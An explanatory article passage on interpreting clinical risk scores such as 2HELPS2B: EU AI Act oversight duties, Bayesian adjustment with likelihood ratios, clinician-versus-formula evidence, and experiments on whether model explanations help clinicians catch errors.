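Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for its users, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its input data and its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Neither article requires that a clinician be able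 to follow the model's whole calculation.

These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

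The Act lists emergency patient triage among the stand-alone uses. Its original text also covers AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, so most clinical risk software would fall under the later date. That could change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into a group of products that most of these duties would not directly apply to.

A paper 2HELPS2B card falls outside the Act, which covers only machine-based systems. A calculator that adds up the points for the same six items is harder to classify. The Act defines AI partly by a system's ability to infer how to produce its output, but the calculator only adds points that a computer search found years earlier.

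## Checking one patient's estimate against clinical judgement

A 64-year-old man in hospital with pneumonia becomes confused, and his doctor orders an EEG. After half an hour, a trained reader reports sharp waves repeating once a second on the left side of the brain, which add one point to his 2HELPS2B score. A seizure eight years ago, for which he takes an epilepsy drug, adds another. His score is 2, so the published table gives him a 27% risk of a seizure. The doctor can check that figure in seven steps:

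1. Make an estimate before looking at the model's.
2. Confirm that the patient resembles those in the data behind the model.
3. Check every input.
4. See which findings account for the number.
5. List the relevant facts that the model leaves out.
6. Adjust the estimate for those facts and nothing else.
7. Record any decision to depart from the model, and the reason for it.

### Estimating before looking

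A doctor who has seen the model's figure may no longer be able to give an independent one. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside an AI's suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. This is a good reason for doctors to settle on their own figure before seeing the model's, although it doesn't prove that doing so keeps their judgement independent.

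Estimating first also has a drawback. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people kept giving weight to their own first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate. A doctor who has written down a 60% risk may be slow to accept the model's estimate of 27%, even if 27% is right.

The written figure is still useful, because a gap between 60% and 27% gives the doctor a reason to look for a cause. The model may have a wrong input or lack an important fact, or the doctor may have misjudged. After a hundred patients, the doctor can also compare both sets of estimates with what happened.

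### The patient, the inputs and the points

The man is in the population that 2HELPS2B covers because he is a hospital patient having an EEG because of his condition and was not admitted for planned epilepsy monitoring. If he were outside that population, the doctor would have no sound way to correct the 27% estimate and should set it aside.

A patient can meet the entry criteria and still be unlike most of the patients whose data were used to build the score. In the data that Struck and colleagues used, only 56 recordings, about 1%, came from patients whose main diagnosis was an inflammatory disease. Of those, 13% contained a seizure (confidence interval 6% to 24%). A doctor therefore has less reason to trust the table when treating such a patient.

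The doctor should then check the inputs. If the event eight years ago was a faint that somebody recorded as a seizure, the man's score is 1 and his risk is 12%. The doctor should also check the time of the EEG report, since later findings may raise the score.

The doctor can easily see which findings account for the 27% estimate. It depends on one EEG pattern and one item in the patient's medical history, and if either one were absent, it would be 12%. His pneumonia, kidneys and drugs don't affect it. With an opaque model, the doctor would have to rely on a post hoc explanation.

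### Adjusting for a fact the score leaves out

The man's wife now tells the doctor that he stopped taking his epilepsy drug two days before he came in. Missed doses are not among the six items.

To adjust the estimate for a finding such as missed doses, the doctor needs a likelihood ratio, which is how common the finding is among patients who have the outcome divided by how common it is among those who don't. If 60% of otherwise similar patients who go on to have a seizure have missed doses, compared with 20% of those who don't have a seizure, the likelihood ratio is 3. These percentages are invented, and in practice the doctor would often have to guess them.

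A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, so the doctor converts the risk to odds, multiplies, and converts back:

odds before = 0.27 / 0.73 ≈ 0.368 (using the unrounded risk)

odds after = 0.368 × 3 = 1.10

risk after = 1.10 / (1 + 1.10) ≈ 52%

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients with a score of 2, the formula predicts that 269 will have a seizure and 731 will not. Of the 269 who have a seizure, 161 have missed doses, as have 146 of the 731 who don't. That makes 307 patients with missed doses, of whom 161 (52%) have a seizure.

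The answer depends on the starting point. Starting from the observed risk of 34% instead, the same likelihood ratio gives 61%.

The adjusted risk depends even more on the guessed likelihood ratio. If the true ratio could be anything from 1.5 to 6, the adjusted risk could be anything from 36% to 69%. That range may still be precise enough to act on. A doctor who would give a drug at a risk of 30% or more doesn't need the exact figure, because the whole range is above that threshold.

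### Counting a finding twice

Suppose the wife had mentioned only the seizure eight years ago, not the missed doses. A doctor who considers the seizure new information and gives it a likelihood ratio of 3 will again arrive at 52%. But the score already includes a point for the old seizure, so the correct risk is still 27%. The doctor has counted the seizure twice and would treat a patient whose risk is below the 30% threshold.

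With 2HELPS2B, the doctor can avoid this mistake by reading the six items. If the seizure was missing from the record, the doctor can fix the score by correcting the input.

With an opaque model, the doctor can't tell how much of the missed doses' effect the estimate already includes, because another input, such as the date of the man's last prescription, may partly stand in for them. The right answer is 52% if the estimate includes none of the effect and 27% if it includes all of it. If it includes half (measured on the log-odds scale), the doctor should multiply the odds by only 1.73, which gives 39%.

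A transparent score reduces this problem but does not remove it. For example, 2HELPS2B does not include an old left-sided injury on a brain scan, but it does include sharp waves, which such an injury might cause. If so, a likelihood ratio taken from patients in general would be too large. The clinician would need a ratio from patients with the same score, which published studies may not report.

Professional radiologists make this kind of error. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own information and gave them too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. Their performance did improve when they had information about the patient that the AI lacked, which supports listing such facts.

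*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses when double-counting shared evidence does the most harm. It defines a model's value to a doctor as the value of their combined information minus the value of the doctor's alone. Even an accurate model therefore adds little if it uses the same evidence as the doctor. When the overlap is small, the model helps even a doctor who double-counts. At moderate overlap, a weak model makes the doctor's decisions worse, so it is better not to show it until it is more accurate. At high overlap, either the doctor or the model should decide alone. These results come from equations and not from observing doctors, but they suggest that a hospital should ask what information a model adds to what its doctors already have.

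### Formulas against clinicians

The advice to adjust only for missing facts comes from a long line of research. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well experts and formulas predict when both have the same data and there are only a few possible outcomes. He concluded that the formula would never do worse.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the evidence, which begins with a 1928 parole score. Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner one point for each of 21 factors in his favour and compared the results with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. Of the men the score classed as unlikely to break parole, 86% kept it, compared with 85% and 80% of the men the two psychiatrists put in that group. Of the men the score classed as likely to break parole, 51% did, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists.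 The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score classified every prisoner.

Two later meta-analyses, by Grove and colleagues (2000) and Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), combined many such comparisons.

| | Predictions compared | Formula better | About equal | Clinician better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 46% | 48% | Under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

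Grove and colleagues counted a method as better if its accuracy was higher by about five percentage points or more. By that standard, the formula usually tied with clinicians or did better, and when it did better, the margin was often large.

Recht argues that formulas outperform clinicians almost by definition, because researchers judge both on their average results. If 30 of 100 patients with identical data will have the outcome, someone who has only those data can do no better than predict "no" for all 100 and be right 70 times. A clinician who picks out ten as exceptions, without further information, will on average be right about three and wrong about seven. The argument assumes that future patients will resemble past ones, and it no longer applies when the clinician knows something that isn't in the data.

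Even then, the extra knowledge may not help much. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a model that used only part of the health record to predict whether a genetic test would find a harmful mutation. The model's AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.78 for the haematologists who ordered the tests, who had met the patients and could read all the notes. Independent haematologists scored 0.72. The confidence intervals are wide, so any of the three could be the best.

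In a trial of treatment for self-injury, a model correctly predicted whether patients would stop in 67% of cases and their therapists did so in 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* reports that adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not improve it. The therapists were also no more accurate when they felt more confident, so a strong feeling that the model is wrong is poor evidence that it is.

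A doctor or a rule may sometimes seem better only because they use different risk thresholds for calling a patient positive. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that this probably explains the differences between diagnostic rules and doctors' judgement. A doctor who calls a patient positive at a risk of 5% will miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms than a rule that does so at 10%.

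### Broken legs

Meehl thought that clinicians should sometimes overrule the formula. In his best-known example, a formula predicts from past behaviour that a professor has a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. But this week the professor has a broken leg, so the chance is close to zero. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare, so anyone who knows about this one should ignore its estimate.

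A broken leg is very strong evidence, since bringing a 90% chance down to 1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1/900. The missed doses, with a ratio of 3, are much weaker evidence, so they justify adjusting the seizure risk but not discarding it. A seizure that began while the doctor was adding up the points would be strong enough evidence to discard the estimate.

The further an estimate is from the decision threshold, the stronger the evidence needed to change the decision. If the doctor would give a drug at a risk of 30%, a patient with a score of 2 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 to cross that threshold, while a patient with a score of 0 needs a ratio of 8.6. Because a slight impression is enough to change the decision for the first patient, it is important to check whether any fact supports that impression.

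| What the doctor finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| A wrong input | Correct it and recalculate |
| A patient unlike those in the data | Set the estimate aside |
| A relevant fact that the model lacks | Adjust with a likelihood ratio |
| A rare fact that settles the matter | Override the model |
| A different overall impression, with no new fact behind it | Keep the estimate, if the model has done well in tests on similar patients |
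| The same error in many patients | Ask the hospital to recalibrate the model |

Clinicians who treat too many patients as exceptions to a model will lose accuracy. Suppose a model's yes-or-no predictions are right for 75 of 100 patients, and a doctor reverses 20 of them on impressions unrelated to the model's errors. About 15 correct predictions become wrong and five wrong ones become correct, so the total falls to 65. If the doctor reverses only four, and the model was wrong about three of those, the total rises to 77. Reversals improve accuracy only when the model is wrong about more than half of the patients the doctor picks, and it is wrong about only a quarter of patients overall. A few decisive facts can identify such patients, but a general impression rarely will.

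### Overrides in practice

Some direct evidence comes from emergency doctors' use of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Several rules help doctors decide who needs a scan, usually by combining a short list of findings with a blood test. *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems* examined 1,566 patients scanned at one teaching hospital in 2018 or 2019, and used their records to work out whether the doctors had followed each rule.

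| Rule | Scans that found a clot, rule followed | Scans that found a clot, rule bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| PERC | 18% | 6% |
| Wells | 19% | 11% |
| Revised Geneva | 26% | 13% |
| YEARS | 18% | 6% |

When doctors had apparently used neither a rule nor the blood test, 15% of scans found a clot.

Radiology Business' *When providers follow CDS guidelines* describes a similar result at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where software gave advice based on the Wells score. When doctors followed the advice, 11.2% of scans found a clot, compared with 4.2% when they overrode it. In most of the overrides, doctors scanned low-scoring patients who had not had the blood test.

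Part of this gap is expected, because the rules advise against scanning low-risk patients, so people scanned against that advice should have fewer clots. But if doctors had mostly overridden the rules because of decisive facts, those scans should have found clots about as often as the others. They found fewer, which suggests that few of the overrides were based on such facts. The studies can't show how often doctors were right to skip a scan that a rule recommended, because they include only patients who were scanned. A yield of 6% also means scanning about 17 people to find one clot, which some doctors may think worthwhile. Those doctors may accept the rule's estimate of risk but disagree with its threshold for scanning.

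Radiology Business also notes that doctors often override such advice without giving any clinical reason. A useful record would contain the model's estimate, the doctor's reason for departing from it, the adjusted estimate, the action taken and, once known, the outcome. For the man with pneumonia, it might read: "Score 2, 27%. Missed epilepsy drug for two days. My estimate 50%. Drug restarted."

Meehl thought that an expert's special insights should be tested the same way as a formula, by counting how often they turn out to be right. A hospital that records when clinicians override the score, and why, can do this, although it has to allow for cases where treatment prevented the predicted outcome. If clinicians give missed doses as the reason every week, missed doses are too common to treat as a rare exception, and the developers should consider adding them to the score.

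### When agreement proves little

When the model and the doctor agree, the doctor may feel more certain than the evidence justifies. Suppose the doctor had read the man's EEG report and history and, like the model, estimated a 27% risk. About 13% of the recordings used to build the score contained a seizure. Someone who treated the two estimates as independent reasons to go above 13% would combine them into a risk of about 48%. But both estimates come from the same two findings, so the risk is still 27%. Their agreement suggests that the doctor weighed the findings sensibly, but it isn't further evidence about the patient.

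The overlap is harder to see when a model has learned from doctors' actions, as the first Epic sepsis model did from antibiotic orders. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained neural networks on 42.9 million American hospital admissions without using any test results. The inputs were basic facts about the patient and the hospital, along with the first day's charges, which show that a doctor ordered a blood test or gave a drug but not what the test found.

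| Outcome | AUC with first-day charges | AUC of earlier models with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Return within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that many models may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", drawing their predictions from what clinicians have already decided to do. If ordering a test raises a patient's estimated risk, the doctor may take the increase as independent support for the suspicion that prompted the test.

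The comparison is rough because the models with full records came from two hospitals and the others from 973, and because simple facts about patients and hospitals provided much of the accuracy in both groups. The models with full records also did better on every outcome, so test results and notes add some accuracy. But the study makes it likely that a model with an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital has learned a good deal from what doctors already suspect.

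The timing of a test can predict survival better than its result. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite a study in which patients with normal white blood cell counts taken at unusual hours were less likely to survive three years than patients with abnormal counts. Doctors don't usually order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient.

Such a model can mislead a doctor whose suspicion proves wrong. If the test comes back normal, the doctor may rule out the disease while the model still gives a high risk because the doctor ordered the test. Puzzled, the doctor may order more tests, which could raise the estimate again.

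The doctor can look for orders, prescriptions and referrals among the model's inputs, and check whether the estimate falls after a normal result. 2HELPS2B has none of these inputs, although its patients had an EEG only because a doctor was already concerned. Agreement and disagreement both count for more when the model uses something the doctor hasn't seen. If a model that analyses the scan itself estimates a high risk of a lung clot, but the doctor's actions suggest a low one, someone should look at the scan again.

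### The uncertainty around one estimate

The 27% is uncertain, because a different sample of patients would have produced a different model. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that models report this uncertainty as a range. CRASH, an online tool for patients with head injuries, already does. For an imaginary 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%.

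The width of the interval around an estimate depends heavily on how many patients the developers had data on. Riley and colleagues built two models of death after a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and one from 500. The model built from 500 patients gave one patient a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. A doctor shown only the 24% would not know how uncertain it was. Patients with unusual combinations of findings also have wider intervals, even in large data sets.

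A wide interval matters most when it includes the decision threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives the example of an interval from 30% to 95%, which may be acceptable if every risk in that range counts as high. If 60% of the plausible values are on one side of the threshold and 40% on the other, Riley and colleagues suggest getting more information before deciding.

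For a point score, the simplest way to get a range is from the observed outcomes of patients with the same score. For a score of 2, a 2HELPS2B display could state, "Of 100 patients with this score, about 34 had a seizure (plausible range 31 to 37)." This range is for the average risk among everyone with that score. Risk also varies with the type of brain injury, so one patient's risk is more uncertain than the range shows.

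Ordinary intervals also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the developers' choices. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* compared models of heart disease and stroke that differed in their variables, handling of missing data and whether they allowed for changes in the rate of disease over time. The usual performance measures did not show how much the estimates for individuals varied between models. Across England, the choice of model could lead to 3.8 million people being wrongly classed as needing a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol.

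Whether to tell the patient about the uncertainty is a separate decision. Many people find a single risk hard enough to interpret, and a range may confuse or worry them. Pictures can make the risk itself easier to understand. According to Gray and colleagues, QRISK3, a British tool for heart disease and stroke, shows the patient's ten-year risk as icons representing 100 people. The patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain an estimate was. One family had heard from a consultant that the patient had a 70% chance of surviving a bone cancer, and later wondered how reliable that figure was. They thought a range might have changed the choice of treatment.

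The same interval around a risk estimate can lead two patients to different decisions. Riley and colleagues imagine an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably decide against a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might worry that the risk could be as high as 10% and ask for another test.

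## What experiments show about clinicians catching model errors

The case for transparent models depends on the assumption that clinicians who can see a model's reasoning will follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. To test it, they give people a task and a model's output, vary how much of the reasoning is visible, and make some of the outputs wrong. The results are mostly disappointing, but most of these experiments tested post hoc explanations, and very few gave clinicians a model whose calculation they could follow.

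### Explanations that let someone check the answer

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that explanations often fail because an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem alone. Suppose a program reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the program or solve the maze. If the program draws its path, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. This can help even if the program makes more mistakes than the person, because the person has to solve only the mazes where the drawn path fails. The check can confirm the program's answer but can't refute it, because a bad path doesn't prove that no good one exists.

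Most explanations don't let a person check whether the model's answer is right. For example, if a model classes a film review as positive, highlighting the words that influenced it most can't show whether the whole review is positive. The person may miss an error because the model's reason is plausible, or reject a correct answer because the reason is bad. Even someone who isn't misled still has to solve the problem from the beginning.

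Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The team did better in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published, and those first five tasks were puzzles and question-answering tasks, not clinical decisions.

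Fok and Weld's theory challenges Rudin's emphasis on explanations that match the model's calculation. For a single decision, they think it matters more whether the user can check the answer. A sound argument for the answer is useful even if the model reached it another way. The exact weights of a huge formula are a faithful explanation, but nobody can use them. Fok and Weld accept that explanations may be more useful for finding faults during development, which is how Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern.

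### What a doctor can verify in a risk estimate

Risk estimates are among the hardest answers to verify, since even the patient's outcome can't show whether a 27% seizure risk was right. This makes it hard to define appropriate reliance. Suppose a model estimates a 27% risk for each of 100 patients, and a doctor gives none of them a drug because the threshold for treatment is 30%. If 27 have a seizure, the usual definition implies that the doctor relied on the model appropriately for 73 patients and inappropriately for 27, although nothing distinguished the two groups beforehand. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following the model is appropriate whenever it can be expected to do better than the person. For a risk model, the evidence that it will do better comes from tests on many patients.

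Good reliance does not guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, with explanations that always reveal whether it is right. Two people accept its correct answers and otherwise decide for themselves. Alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. Their accuracy with the AI is:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

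0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but one makes far more mistakes, so Fok and Weld recommend measuring the accuracy of the final decisions.

Their theory allows that transparent risk models may help somewhat, because a doctor can quickly check the inputs and the sum in a score such as 2HELPS2B, though not whether the resulting risk is accurate. Experiments are needed to show whether people make these checks when they can.

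### A visible formula and a large mistake

The largest test of a fully transparent model involved apartment prices. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw all eight facts and the same predicted prices, but only some people saw the model's formula. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

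In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But for ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-fact model followed theirs. On average, participants would have done better by accepting the model's predicted price.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it counted every bathroom at full value. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

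This result counts against the argument that a transparent model helps people notice what it leaves out. Participants who were shown the two-fact formula could see that it did not include bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. Participants also had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who understood the formula could guess its high figure accurately, and may then have stayed close to it.

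In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they heard about the model, then revised their prices. Seeing the formula made no clear difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-fact model and dropped the guessing step. Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the mistake less. The effect was modest. Based on the published statistics, a random person with the opaque model would make a larger correction than a random person who saw the formula about 60% of the time. With the warning, both groups made larger corrections and did not clearly differ.

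At best, participants caught mistakes as well with the visible formula as with the opaque model, but this result may not carry over to doctors. The participants received a flat payment of $1 to $2.50 and were not property experts, whereas a neurologist who hears that a patient has stopped taking an epilepsy drug knows immediately that it matters. Six yes-or-no findings are also easier to take in than dollar amounts for eight measurements. The 12 German doctors who reviewed risk functions read most of them correctly, but that study did not test whether reading them improved decisions about patients. The apartment experiments therefore give more reason to test transparent scores with clinicians than to expect the scores to fail.

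### EEG examples that a reader can compare

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, including Rudin, 2024) introduces a model that is at least partly transparent and tests it with clinicians. The model sorts short EEG recordings into six categories, including seizures and some of the repeating patterns that count towards 2HELPS2B. It compares a new recording with stored examples, multiplies each example's similarity to the recording by a weight for how strongly that example represents a pattern, and adds up the results for each pattern. In one case, an example with a similarity of 0.911 and a weight of 0.430 added 0.392 to its pattern's total.

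The user sees the new recording beside the closest examples, which the system used in its calculation. However, a neural network measures the similarity, and the user cannot see how it does so.

Eight people classified 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the system's help and once without. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, and none was an EEG expert. Their average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight were more accurate with help. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, because a person can compare the waves by eye and decide whether the match is convincing.

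The experiment compared the system with no AI at all, so it does not show that the visible examples caused the improvement. An opaque system that gave only the name of the pattern might have helped as much. A Duke University release (Medical Xpress, 2024) reports that these users also did better than people helped by a similar opaque system in a previous study, but differences in the participants or recordings between the two studies could explain that result.

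An overall rise in accuracy doesn't show that people caught the system's mistakes, since they would also improve by copying an accurate system every time. The recordings were probably also easier than usual, because Barnett and colleagues chose ones on which experts largely agreed. In the full collection, two raters gave the same answer only 52% of the time.

### Wrong advice with an explanation attached

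Most experiments with clinicians test advice that comes with a separate explanation. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician made 5 choices without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine learning model. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Clinicians scored 1 for a drug that a panel of five experts considered best, 0.5 for a fair choice and 0 for a poor one.

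| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong, with four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong, with relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered the scores, and the average was lowest when the advice came with a list of facts from the patient's history. The differences between the types of explanation could be due to chance, so the list may not have made matters worse, but there is no sign that it helped. Overall, a wrong recommendation lowered the score by about twice as much as a correct one raised it, and the rise could be due to chance.

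The clinicians also made little use of good advice. Following every recommendation would have given them a score of 0.667, but they averaged 0.356 with advice, almost the same as without it. They may have had good reasons to disagree with the panel, since the best antidepressant for a patient is often unclear. The researchers told them that each recommendation came from a different model, so they could not learn how reliable any model was.

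Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations could help clinicians spot a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The participants decided whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. A standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Deliberately biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

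The explanations contained a clue to the model's errors because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But they highlighted areas of an image, so clinicians still had to guess what the model had found there. A named input such as "age over 80" might have been easier to question, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test that.

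Explanations can also add little when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. The last increase could be due to chance.

Some experiments cannot detect over-reliance because they include no wrong advice, so a clinician who accepted all the advice without reading it would get a perfect score. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it tested only cases in which the advice was correct.

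### Insulin doses and explanations that experts corrected

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI's advice with and without an explanation. A neural network at a Shanghai hospital recommends insulin doses, and a second method lists the ten facts that most affected each dose. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 past cases. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 units when they saw the recommended dose, and 0.89 units when they also saw the explanation.

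The improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was larger than chance would explain, but chance could explain the 0.12 units of it attributed to the explanation. Practice may also have contributed, because all the clinicians saw the same cases under each condition, with the conditions in the same order and at least a week apart. Clinicians with one to three years of experience improved most, and those with more experience barely changed.

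He and colleagues also tested false explanations. In ten cases, they kept the recommended dose but shuffled the facts and their effects in the explanation. The AI's help became less beneficial and sometimes harmful, especially for junior clinicians. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so the result doesn't show how much clinicians changed their doses. It does suggest that clinicians respond to the content of an explanation, and that a bad one can make good advice less useful.

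The way the team produced the good explanations could hide errors in the model. Three experts reviewed early versions, and engineers added rules that forced the explanations to agree with medical knowledge. The share of items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the rules changed only the explanations, not the network that chose the doses. If the network had learned a misleading pattern, like the one for asthma and pneumonia, this process could have removed it from the explanation while it still affected the dose. That cannot happen with an additive model, because correcting a curve also corrects the prediction.

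### Confidence, agreement, accuracy and outcomes

Developers often report that clinicians trust a system or feel more confident using it, but these feelings can change without any change in the quality of decisions. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, which uses a neural network to estimate the risk of death within a year for people with kidney failure and the risk of premature birth for pregnant women. The display shows how the patient's risk has changed over time and which facts influenced it most, and a language model writes a summary. Sixteen clinicians in China assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary record.

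| Comparison | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues: no advice, then wrong advice | 3.67 to 3.62 out of 5 | Score fell from 0.357 to 0.299 |
| He and colleagues: dose alone, then dose with explanation | 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10 | Error fell from 1.01 to 0.89 units; may be chance |
| Zhu and colleagues: ordinary record, then AICare | 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 | Rose from 62.5% to 72.5%; may be chance |

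The psychiatrists and their colleagues chose worse drugs after wrong advice but felt almost as sure as before. Clinicians' confidence clearly rose with AICare, but the evidence on accuracy is very limited. It comes from eight clinicians in one kidney department, who got 25 of 40 assessments right without AICare and 29 of 40 right with it. The five senior clinicians improved from 14 to 20 correct out of 25, while the three junior ones fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. All of these differences could be due to chance.

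Zhu and colleagues also had to judge each risk estimate by one patient's outcome. They counted an estimate as correct if it was above 50% and the patient died, or below 50% and the patient survived. A clinician who reasonably estimated a 40% risk for a patient who then died was marked wrong. With so few patients, this method can't distinguish good estimates from lucky ones.

Agreement with a model is a different measure, since a clinician may agree because the reasons are good or because agreeing is easy. People may also describe a tool in ways that don't match how they use it. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar with it. Yet people with more familiarity tended to rate the recommendations as more useful.

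None of these experiments shows whether explanations improve patients' health. The clinicians worked with invented patients or old records, so their decisions could not affect anyone's care. A dose closer to an expert panel's choice is encouraging, but a trial would have to show that patients had better-controlled blood sugar or fewer dangerous lows.

### Automation bias, time pressure and overload

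The biased predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment probably did harm through automation bias, with clinicians following them without weighing other evidence. Automation bias also appeared in the apartment experiments, where a model overpriced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people without the model came closer to the sale price than people with it. Expertise gives only limited protection, since even very experienced radiologists did far worse on mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

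Less experienced clinicians may be more likely to follow incorrect AI advice. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which novices did so despite claiming to be sceptical. In their own study, screen recordings of 12 clinicians showed that senior clinicians examined points on the risk chart more than three times as often as junior ones. Senior clinicians averaged 132 seconds per case with AICare and 114 without it, while junior clinicians averaged 75 with it and 111 without. This pattern suggests that some clinicians use an explanation to check the AI while others use it to finish sooner, but only three of the 12 were junior and the differences in time could be due to chance.

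Checking a model takes time that clinicians may not have. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* argues that understanding a model takes substantial time, and reports that some participants rushed through its questionnaire, though they had less reason to rush than a doctor on a busy ward.

More information can also make checking harder, even when a display feels easier to use. Of the four displays in the first two apartment experiments, the visible eight-fact formula led to the largest errors in people's price estimates. Several clinicians found AICare's risk chart cluttered when it showed many measurements at once, but they reported a lower mental workload with AICare than with the ordinary record (42 out of 100, compared with 47).

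Clinicians caught some of AICare's mistakes. Its written summary mentioned a digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none, and a senior doctor noticed the contradiction. The error was easy to verify because the doctor only had to compare one statement with the record. A wrongly recorded seizure in a 2HELPS2B score would be similarly easy to verify if the doctor checked that item against a reliable history.

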